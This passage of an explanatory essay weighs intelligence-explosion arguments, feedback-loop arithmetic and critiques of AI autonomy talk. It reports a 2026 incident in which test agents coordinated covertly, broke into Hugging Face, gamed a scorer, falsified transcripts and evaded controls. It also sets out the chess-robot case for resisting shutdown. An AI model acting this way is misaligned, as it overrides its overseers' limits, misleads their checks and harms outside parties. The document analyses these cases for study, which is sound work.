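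To support the second premise, Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation is not extendible either, at least on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning probably was extendible, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

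The third premise is a more exact version of Good's argument. Suppose that people build a system more intelligent than themselves by some amount, δ. If that system can build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and so on, then enough steps will lead to AI++. This premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis may be false. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations followed.

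Chalmers illustrated the argument's weak point with a parody, prompted by a teacher in one of his audiences who remarked that what holds for designing machines may also hold for teaching people. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teachers also teach future teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Supporters of an intelligence explosion have to show that designing AI is different. Chalmers suspected that the argument depended on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

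None of the three premises requires technology to follow its own course. They mostly concern what people and machines would be *able* to do. Chalmers uses the qualifier "absent defeaters" to cover the entire question of whether they would do it.

### A decision not to build

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divides them into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include a lack of interest in building the next system and deliberate prevention by legal, financial or military means. Either kind could stop the process before AI exists or at any later stage. An AI+ might decline to build a successor because people designed it that way or because it judged that a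 successor would not serve its interests.

So a government ban on the research, or a company's loss of interest in it, would not refute Chalmers. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any. He also said that considerations internal to AI could not rule defeaters out. To estimate how likely defeaters are, a forecaster needs to know about politics, business and war, which critics from STS accuse forecasters of ignoring.

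Some readers have taken the clause "absent defeaters" for a trick. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took it to mean the absence of anything that may get in the way. But Chalmers had explicitly rejected this definition because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial. If the proportionality thesis is false, for example, AI++ will not appear even if everyone wants it and nobody interferes, and the argument is refuted. A ban that prevented AI++ would not refute the argument, because it would count as a defeater. Prinz (2013) read the clause correctly, as making AI++ likely but not quite inevitable, with a probability that depends on how likely the defeaters are.

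A more serious complaint is that Chalmers treats building advanced AI as normal. In a footnote, he assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. "Absent defeaters" therefore means something like "provided that enough people want to build it and nothing prevents them". The two phrases are logically equivalent, but describing a refusal as a defeater makes construction sound like the natural course of events and human choice like an interruption. An STS critic would point out that construction also requires choices, by investors who pay for it, engineers who agree to do the work and officials who permit the power stations. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the historian Alex Roland on military technology. Roland prefers to say that technology opens a door and people decide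 whether to walk through it. Jedlička adds that people also decide to open the door.

This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it does not make Chalmers a determinist. A determinist in the critics' sense would have to say that the motive to build will always exist, or that the motive makes no difference. Chalmers does mention one reason to expect the motive to exist. When he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. One conversation there is thin evidence about governments, and Chalmers reports it in a footnote.

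### Nordmann's "if" and "when"

Three years before Chalmers published his argument, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how people come to treat a conditional claim as if its condition had been met. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), which is about nanotechnology and human enhancement, criticises enthusiasts and opponents alike for constructing an incredible future, treating it as established, and only then debating whether it is good or bad.

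Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* explains that the trick is to run "if" and "then" together. A writer supposes that some technology is possible, say machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule, then describes what would follow in enough detail to make action seem necessary now. The reader ends up worrying about *when* it will happen, although nobody has given a reason to think that it will. Nordmann also objected that ethical concern is "a scarce resource" that people should not use on incredible futures while existing developments need attention.

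In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) denied a factual premise of the singularity, that technical progress had sped up. Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes him saying that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, and less still than his grandparents. He was born in 1956, so his experience was mainly of the information age. His objection is a good one against Kurzweil, whose law requires progress across technology as a whole to accelerate. It does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, which doesn't require past acceleration because he expects the change to come when machines take over designing machines.

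The charge about "if" and "when" is more relevant to Chalmers, and his clause answers part of it. He attaches the condition to every premise and keeps it in the conclusion, so the argument remains conditional throughout. On scarce attention, he wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. But his argument gives a reader who thinks the chance is closer to one in a million no reason to raise that estimate, and Nordmann could still call the future incredible.

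Writers can also drop a condition when they move on to consequences. The clearest example is Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he named disinclination as the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one, and said he would assume from then on that there were no defeaters. That is an ordinary simplification, but in the next paragraph he wrote that a singularity might already be unavoidable, and compared society to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the power. His reason was that governments find it very hard to resist market forces, as their slow progress on climate change shows. This is a claim about politics, and it needs far more support than one comparison. Hutter himself added that resistance was "not impossible".

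Chalmers also made a determinist remark in the reply to his commentators. Discussing whether to keep an AI+ permanently confined, he wrote that as technology progresses it is "probably inevitable" that someone will produce an unconfined one. His three premises do not support this claim, which requires the further assumption that at least one person who could build such a system will want to and nobody will stop them.

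Nordmann's objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it does apply to some of the prose around it. Readers can still use his test on any later forecast by identifying the condition it depends on and checking whether the forecaster still states that condition when giving advice.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Economists and forecasters have since replaced Chalmers's verbal proportionality thesis with a number, the returns parameter *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of cumulative research input. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use *r* to ask whether progress would speed up or fade once AI did the research.

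Let *A* be the level of the software and *R* all the research that anyone has ever done on it. The model assumes that *A* grows in proportion to *R* raised to the power *r*. To double *A*, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). While people do the research, the pace depends on how many of them an employer hires. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. Each new doubling then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, and the AI works at twice the speed. Dividing one by the other gives the time that each doubling takes compared with the one before:

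2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, the result is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.8, the result is about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer. If *r* is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The table illustrates this mechanism, assuming that the first doubling takes twelve months. That figure is invented, and the example is not a forecast. The last column adds a fixed six-month delay to every doubling for safety tests, a regulator's approval or the construction of a data centre.

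| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.2 with six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.7 months | 14.3 months | 16.7 months |
| 5th doubling | 7.6 months | 24 months | 13.6 months |
| 10th doubling | 4.2 months | 57 months | 10.2 months |
| 20th doubling | 1.3 months | 27 years | 7.3 months |
| First ten together | 6.3 years | 24.6 years | 11.3 years |

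With *r* at 1.2 and no delay, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the model must break down before then, but "explosion" refers to this pattern of shrinking doubling times. With *r* at 0.8, the same loop runs and AI still does all the research, but progress slows down, so AI that improves AI is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

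### Six months for permission

The delay changes the shape of the growth as well as its timing. However fast the AI becomes, no doubling can take less than six months, so growth can never be faster than an exponential curve that doubles twice a year. This rules out infinitely many doublings in nine years. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued similarly that a "simple resistive term" will make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always some resistance.

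Even so, software that doubles every six months improves about a thousandfold in five years, and a government might find that no easier to handle than a true explosion. The delay also has to stay fixed to prevent acceleration, and that is up to the company and its regulator. If the company starts work on the next version while it waits for approval of the last, or uses AI to shorten the tests, the six months will shrink and the acceleration can return.

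Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found a similar effect in a simulation. His artificial agents search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses, and more intelligent agents choose better hypotheses but cannot test them any faster. In a digital setting where most hypotheses were useless, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner than a regular one. When Luuk added ten steps that needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times sooner, because it wastes little time on bad ideas and so spends nearly all its time waiting. This result follows partly from the simulation's rules, since no agent can persuade an official to hurry or find a way round the checkpoint. Luuk therefore shows only that greater intelligence does not by itself get past institutions if they hold firm.

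Other decisions enter the model at different points. Someone has to buy the computers, keep paying for electricity, and decide how much computing capacity goes to research and how much to serving customers. If a company permanently halves the research share, every doubling takes twice as long, but with *r* at 1.2 each is still 11% shorter than the last, so the cut delays an explosion without preventing it. If the company instead cuts the share by 11% at every doubling to meet growing customer demand, the acceleration disappears. Stopping the research completely ends the process at any value of *r*.

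### Is *r* a fact of nature?

An STS critic can concede all this and still object to *r* itself. In the model, people control money and permission, but nature seems to set the productivity of research. Kurzweil's model had a similar weakness, since he assumed a constant yield of knowledge from computing.

Part of *r* does seem to lie outside anyone's control: if good algorithms are rare, nobody can make them common. But analysts can't observe *r* directly. They infer it from records of past research at particular companies, which chose what problems to work on, how many experiments to run and which tests to count as progress. If a laboratory moves its researchers from a nearly exhausted problem to a fresh one, the measured returns will change even though the laws of nature have not. *r* is therefore best treated as an estimate of how a sociotechnical system has performed, and there is reason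 to be wary of forecasts that hold it constant over twenty doublings after the people who produced the data have left that system.

The example assumed that software twice as good does research twice as fast on the same computers, but a shortage of computing power could prevent this. AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips however clever the researcher is. With *r* at 1.2, research has to run at least 1.78 times as fast after each doubling or progress will not accelerate, which leaves little room for delays while researchers wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, and its two models give opposite answers. In one, labour replaces computing power readily, so a fixed stock of chips need not stop an explosion.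 The other accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier and finds that labour can hardly replace computing power, so the shortage of chips would hold research back. The disagreement is about how laboratories work, and better data could resolve it.

Some modellers do exclude society. Jedlička criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) in which AI systems reach the singularity through recursive self-improvement, and quotes their statement that it "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions", apart from limited resources. He objects that such unhindered progress is highly unlikely, because technology develops within a wider society. He is surely right, but the statement also openly declares a simplifying assumption, as physicists do when they calculate the path of a falling body without air resistance. The assumption becomes a problem if someone treats the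 model's result as a forecast, just as ignoring air resistance would give a wrong prediction for a falling feather.

The word "external" is more revealing, because a strike, a war or a new law comes from outside the system only if the system consists of AI and its resources and includes no people. Chalmers at least explicitly mentions the possible decision. Jedlička distinguishes determinism as a philosophical belief from determinism as a method, in which the writer of a scenario has technical momentum drive events and adds society afterwards. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's assumption fits the method, which one can adopt without holding the belief.

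Fisher and Severini sketch an account of progress that restores the role of society. They compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, which are obstacles that hold up progress until somebody overcomes them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if innovations grow faster, the world is on the way to a singularity. They expect none of these conditions to last, and they note that sceptics such as Theodore Modis would expect wars and economic crises to interrupt the trend.

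Their three cases roughly match values of *r* below, equal to and above 1, except that their bottlenecks can be anything from a missing idea to an industry that fails to supply a part. This makes the sketch more realistic but harder to test, because they propose no unit for counting bottlenecks. They conclude that no one can prove scientifically which of the three cases holds. That seems too pessimistic about AI research over the next few years, because researchers can at least measure whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. It is more plausible for the very long run.

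### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the argument without relying on any claim about society. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow as fast as the hypothesis requires.

Thorstad first argues that accounts of an intelligence explosion make extraordinary claims, which need extraordinary evidence. Most of them involve hyperbolic growth, which heads towards infinity at a definite date, as in the example with *r* at 1.2. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points to a precedent from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population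 and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, largely because people had fewer children, and the United Nations now expects the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example also supports the STS critics, because a trend that looked like a law changed when millions of people acted differently.

Chalmers has less to prove than Bostrom. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers claimed only that AI++ would arrive "within decades" of AI+, and twenty years fits that claim. A slower transition also leaves people more time to intervene. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, expect a slow transition for a different reason. They distinguish intelligence from "techne", the general ability to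 solve problems with the help of tools and other technology. Human techne has improved enormously while human intelligence has hardly changed, and techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that machines would take a long time to overtake human techne, and that human organisations could keep control of the machines.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's Law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research effort, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem,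 because the remaining ideas are harder for any researcher to find.

The facts are sound, but they do not settle whether an explosion would happen, because *r* already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Even with *r* at 1.2, research becomes steadily less productive, and after ten doublings each unit of it yields only about a three-hundredth of the percentage growth it did at the start. The explosion continues because research by then runs about a thousand times as fast. Thorstad's own example of chips also shows this. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That implies an *r* of roughly 5, assuming that cumulative research grew about as fast as annual research. Chip research therefore became much harder but would still have met the condition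 for an explosion if chips could have done all of it. They could not, and designing AI software may offer much lower returns than making transistors smaller.

Thorstad acknowledges that several arguments for the singularity already include declining productivity, but answers that even a small rate of decline becomes large over many cycles. This is true, but growth in research capacity also compounds. Eth and Davidson in effect reply by comparing the two rates, arguing that past returns to software research are high enough to make an explosion plausible once AI does the research. A critic can still object that they extrapolate from a short and unusual period.

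His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times as fast, because the tenth part takes as long as before. Search algorithms, for example, may have little room left to improve after decades of work. A proponent has to show that every slow part of AI research will speed up, or that researchers can work around the parts that don't. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether computing power would remain a bottleneck. The slow part may also be a person who has to give approval, which is one of the social conditions that Thorstad left out.

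### The loop in 2026

All these models describe what happens once AI does the research, and by late 2026 AI was doing some of that research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it both defined "led" and used its own models to make the ratings.

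Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Thorstad's arithmetic suggests why a 26% share might not produce one. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time, and Claude presumably also helps with projects that people lead.

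These figures are almost no help in estimating *r*. They indicate how much research Anthropic has handed to AI, whereas *r* concerns how much improvement a given amount of research produces. To estimate *r*, an analyst would have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff, and then see whether successive improvements arrived faster. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but part of it reflects Anthropic's decisions about which work to hand over.

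## Does talk of autonomous AI hide the people who build and run it?

Talk of autonomous AI often hides the people who build and run it, but their involvement doesn't show that they have it under control. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, made the fullest case that such talk misleads, and blamed public fear of AI on two mistakes. The first is confusion about the word "autonomy", which leads people to credit machines with something like human freedom. The second is "sociotechnical blindness", their name for overlooking the people whose decisions make an AI system what it is.

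Johnson and Verdicchio worried about a third sense of "autonomous" besides the engineer's and Ellul's, the one that describes a person who can choose what to do and answer for it.

### A program that buys shares

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a computational artefact from an AI system. The artefact is the device or program, such as a thermostat or a robot vacuum cleaner. The AI system is the artefact together with the people who work with it and the institutions that give its output meaning. A military drone may select its own targets, but somebody decides when to launch it, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

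Their main example is a program that trades shares. It connects to a server, compares companies by criteria written into its code, and buys shares in the best one. If two companies tie for first place, one version of the program sends a message to its user, who picks. Another version breaks the tie itself, perhaps by taking the older company or generating a random number.

Johnson and Verdicchio think that needing no help, which makes the second version seem more autonomous, is not enough for autonomy. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help either, and nobody would call it autonomous. Its programmer fixed every step when writing the code, whereas the trading program's purchases depend on data that arrives while it runs. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore call an artefact autonomous if conditions in its environment determine its course of action at run time, without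 human intervention. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor has more of it than one on a timer, because the owner doesn't have to switch it off when it rains.

The user wanted the shares, and the designers chose the criteria and the rule for ties. Nothing in this definition implies that the trading program has any interest in the shares.

### Unpredictable but not free

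A machine that surprises people can seem to have a will of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute the surprise to what the observer doesn't know. Anyone who ranked the companies by the trading program's criteria could predict what it would buy. To predict how it breaks a tie, the observer would also need to know the rule. If the rule uses a random number, the observer needs the formula and the exact millisecond at which the program applied it, which even the designer is unlikely to know. If the designer made the tie depend on which way a photon travels at a half-silvered mirror, nobody could predict the purchase. But the program would have no more freedom than before, and it would still buy one of the same two companies.

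They add that designers limit the surprises by deciding what a machine can sense and what it can do. A robot vacuum cleaner takes an unpredictable path across the floor but never climbs the wall. Learning does not remove such limits. A Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users picked up racial slurs, but it did not learn to use internet banking.

The critics are right that unpredictability is not evidence of free will. Their point about limits is reassuring only if the machine can do little. A program that can write and run other programs on a networked computer can do almost anything software can do. Its limits are set by what the computers permit, which may be more than the designers believe.

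### The killer chess robot

In the second half of their paper, Johnson and Verdicchio criticise two writers on the dangers of advanced AI, Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy. Omohundro imagined a robot that values only playing chess. He argued that it would kill a person who tried to unplug it, since nothing in its goal counts against murder, and that it would break into computers and rob banks to get money and computing power for more chess. Yampolskiy imagined a machine told to make everyone happy, which might do so by giving people lobotomies or a daily dose of ecstasy.

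Johnson and Verdicchio object that a "drive for self-protection" is a metaphor when applied to a robot. In any existing machine, they say, such behaviour would come from instructions that people gave it. They also argue that somebody must have given the chess-playing robot sensors that detect a hand reaching for the plug and an arm that can hold a knife, because playing chess requires neither. They write that it is believing in magic to imagine that a robot could pull a trigger unless its software contains the command and its body has a part to carry it out.

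Sociotechnical blindness lets such stories leave the builders out. Before anything like the chess robot could exist, people would have to decide which research to fund, what hardware to connect, where to use the machine and who should watch it. A story that omits these decisions makes it look as if present AI could lead to superintelligence without them, and in this way a mistake about machines can encourage technological determinism. The charge fits the chess robot story, which starts after all the decisions have been made, better than it fits Chalmers, whose argument allows for people deciding not to build.

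Johnson and Verdicchio use the same reasoning against the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Matthias thought nobody could have foreseen this and nobody could justly be blamed for it. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

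That is easier to say after the accident. Designers use machine learning largely because they cannot list every situation in advance, so they may also miss the dangerous ones. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that a command can enter a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning", but they give this little attention. They suggest that someone who read a vacuum cleaner's code and found no operation for square roots could be sure that the machine would never compute one. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, because its abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and it contains no list of permitted actions.

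### Treating "AI" as one thing

Some critics think the word "AI" is itself a problem. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how AI came to seem a single thing, even as people argue about it. She warns that even hostile arguments about what AI will do reinforce the idea that there is one such thing and that it acts. She does not deny that the techniques exist and are spreading, but she wants critics to look at where people use particular techniques, and with what effects. By that standard, Johnson and Verdicchio make only part of the change needed, since they add people to the "AI system" but keep the general noun.

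Like "autonomy", other words in the field have both a technical meaning and a more human one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give the example of "hallucination", which technically means that a model has produced false output but suggests a mind that misperceives. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, though researchers usually measure something much narrower. LaCroix and colleagues argue that the human associations of such words attract attention and investment, while speakers can retreat to the technical meaning when challenged. They call this "glosslighting" and think speakers can do it without intending to deceive. Johnson and Verdicchio had asked researchers to speak more clearly, but if LaCroix and colleagues are right, many have little incentive to do so.

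Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, classify views of AI by whether they hold that people can control it and that it carries social values. In this scheme, a determinist thinks that AI is neutral and beyond control. Hipólito and Podosky argue that AI carries values and can be controlled, a position they take from critical theory, the tradition that studies how power shapes institutions and ideas. They argue that AI seems out of control because those who control it may have motives at odds with the public interest. They accept that AI may raise legitimate fears for human survival but trace those fears to the people in charge. Seymour Melman had earlier made much the same objection to talk of runaway weapons.

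This explains well why AI can feel uncontrollable to people who have no say in it. But a company can have great power over the public without being able to control its own product.

### Goals without a will

Someone who fears advanced AI can accept everything that Johnson and Verdicchio say about free will. Omohundro's argument applies to a robot that chooses whichever action leads to the most chess being played, even if the robot isn't afraid to die.

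Suppose, for example, that the robot will win 100 more games if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it, and that blocking the plug would take the time it needs to win five of those games. If the chance of being unplugged is *p*, doing nothing yields 100 × (1 − *p*) wins on average, while blocking the plug yields 95. Blocking therefore wins more games on average whenever *p* is above 5%. The person at the plug is in the same danger whether or not "self-protection" is a metaphor for this behaviour.

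The example does assume that the robot really chooses actions in this way, that it can block the plug, and that nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Johnson and Verdicchio's question about arms and sensors is a good challenge to the second assumption for a chess robot, but a poor one when the builders have given the machine a general-purpose computer to work with. The first assumption is harder to judge for present systems, because developers train language models on many kinds of reward rather than writing a single goal into them.

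The philosopher Michael Wheeler only partly supports this reply. In *Autonomy*, he distinguishes a demanding kind of autonomy, in which an agent forms its own plan of life and revises it in the light of experience, from a milder kind, in which people have handed a machine control over some task, as with driverless cars and autonomous weapons. He suggests that the worst scenarios would look plausible only if a superintelligence had the demanding kind, which favours Johnson and Verdicchio. But he also thinks that machines with only the milder kind may already be a legitimate concern. If Omohundro's robot could exist, it would be a counterexample to Wheeler's suggestion about superintelligence, since it has no plan of life and pursues a goal that somebody else chose.

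The second part of the reply is that a company can be fully responsible for a machine it cannot reliably stop, just as a dog's owner may be liable for a bite whether or not the owner could have held the dog back. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the behaviour of computational artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them", but designing an artefact does not guarantee control over it.

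### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

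On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, and three outside researchers published their own. Two were from the testing organisation METR and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

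Much of the background consists of decisions that people made. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives most of them:

- OpenAI had trained the main model involved, which it never intended to release, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Training had also rewarded some kinds of cheating, which OpenAI had not intended, and cheating then became more common.
- The test included tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
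- OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength.
- An internal team noticed messages between agents, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
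- Early in July, agents overloaded an internal service and put it out of action. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the software OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running on these tests. It also reports an experiment that supports Johnson and Verdicchio's distinction between artefact and system, because the same models behaved very differently inside a different system. When OpenAI later gave its models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that surround ordinary ChatGPT, their tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and a hundredfold reduction may still leave some attacks among tens of thousands of agents.

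The rest is harder to describe as a human decision. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Nobody told the agents to contact one another or to attack another company. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a sense, the agents took orders from each other. OpenAI describes one that had paused over doing unauthorised harm but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

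The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many of them had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they assumed the scoring program would check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Designers and operators had chosen the goal of passing the test, but the agents' actions served neither that goal nor OpenAI's purposes.

OpenAI names the search for solutions as a primary driver of the attack, whereas the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested in July that the models had not known they were hacking. Transcripts that the outside researchers later read are evidence against this, because some agents had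 written that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

Critics of describing AI in human terms would be wary of calling that a guilty conscience. The evidence comes from the models' "chain of thought", the text they generate before acting, and LaCroix and colleagues doubt that such text shows anything like human reasoning. Many agents went ahead after producing this text, which matters more for the argument about risk.

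### Which side the incident supports

Johnson and Verdicchio wrote in 2017 that robots like Omohundro's were impossible with the computing available then and "for the foreseeable future". Nine years later, agents were breaking into computers in pursuit of a test score, without anyone having given them a will of their own. This is close to one of Omohundro's predictions.

His "drive for self-protection" fits the evidence less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. The evidence that agents resisted correction is also mixed. They got round OpenAI's controls again soon after the company tightened them, and they had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined. But both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and saw little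 or no sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. When OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 19 July, they were able to stop the remaining test runs.

The agents had a great deal of machine autonomy, but the incident does not support autonomism, the claim that technology develops outside human control. OpenAI chose to train the models, run the test, and start again after the first warnings.

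Public accounts did not leave the people out entirely, either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the company's failures in its headline, while CyberScoop's *OpenAI* led with "agent behavior" that had "formed in May". OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed" and admitted on the same page that its monitors had been off and that it should have responded earlier.

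The independent evidence is more lopsided. Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but the public depends mostly on OpenAI to learn what its staff decided. OpenAI set the dates that the outside researchers could examine and agreed seven questions with them, most of which concerned the agents' conduct. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was outside the researchers' remit. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, and it removed some detail about how it had trained the main model. This dependence on OpenAI is a practical form of sociotechnical blindness. It also fits Hipólito and Podosky's concern with who holds control, as does the fact that Hugging Face had no say in a test that ended on its servers.

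Knowing who made the decisions helps show what could have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for similar tests, and it paused some training after the incident. But an alert works only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the agents carry on.

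## Can a forecast help to bring about what it predicts?

A forecast can help to bring about a possible event if people believe the forecast and act on it. A forecast that changes the chance of what it predicts in this way is called performative. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion may be performative because the people who decide how much to spend on AI read them and sometimes write them.

Critics describe a process that goes roughly like this:

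1. A forecast persuades investors, officials or researchers that far more capable AI is coming soon.
2. They put money, chips and careers into building it.
3. Rivals see the spending and match it, even if they doubted the forecast.
4. With more people and computers at work on the problem, the technology arrives sooner.
5. Each advance looks like proof that the forecast was right, which persuades more people.

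The process can fail at several points. Funding may not produce the predicted result, or the forecast may alarm people so much that they prevent it. Each step needs its own evidence, but critics often write as though the whole process were plainly under way.

### A run on a sound bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank. In 1932 the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank soon fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

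Another of his examples is more like the competition over AI. Two countries believe that war between them is "inevitable", and each sees the other's moves as offensive and its own as defensive. Both build up weapons, and the expectation of war helps to cause the war.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially *false* belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The prophet then cites what happened as proof of having been right all along. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists later names for the idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". A performative forecast is a looser concept, since it need not be false at the start or come entirely true.

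A forecast can make an event more likely and still overstate its chance. As an invented example, suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within a decade if nobody expects it, and that each percentage point of belief adds half a point to the chance by attracting investment. If everyone comes to believe a forecast of 60%, the chance rises to 10 + 30 = 40%. The forecast has quadrupled the chance and is still too high. The only forecast that would be accurate once everyone believed it is 20%, because 10 + ½ × 20 = 20. In general, if the starting chance is *a* and each point of belief adds *k* points, with *k* below 1, the accurate forecast is *a*/(1 − *k*).

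The value of *k* can also be negative, as when a forecast leads people to take precautions. If the starting chance is 40% and each point of belief lowers it by half a point, a forecast of 60% leaves a chance of 10%. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy", though he mentioned it only in a footnote.

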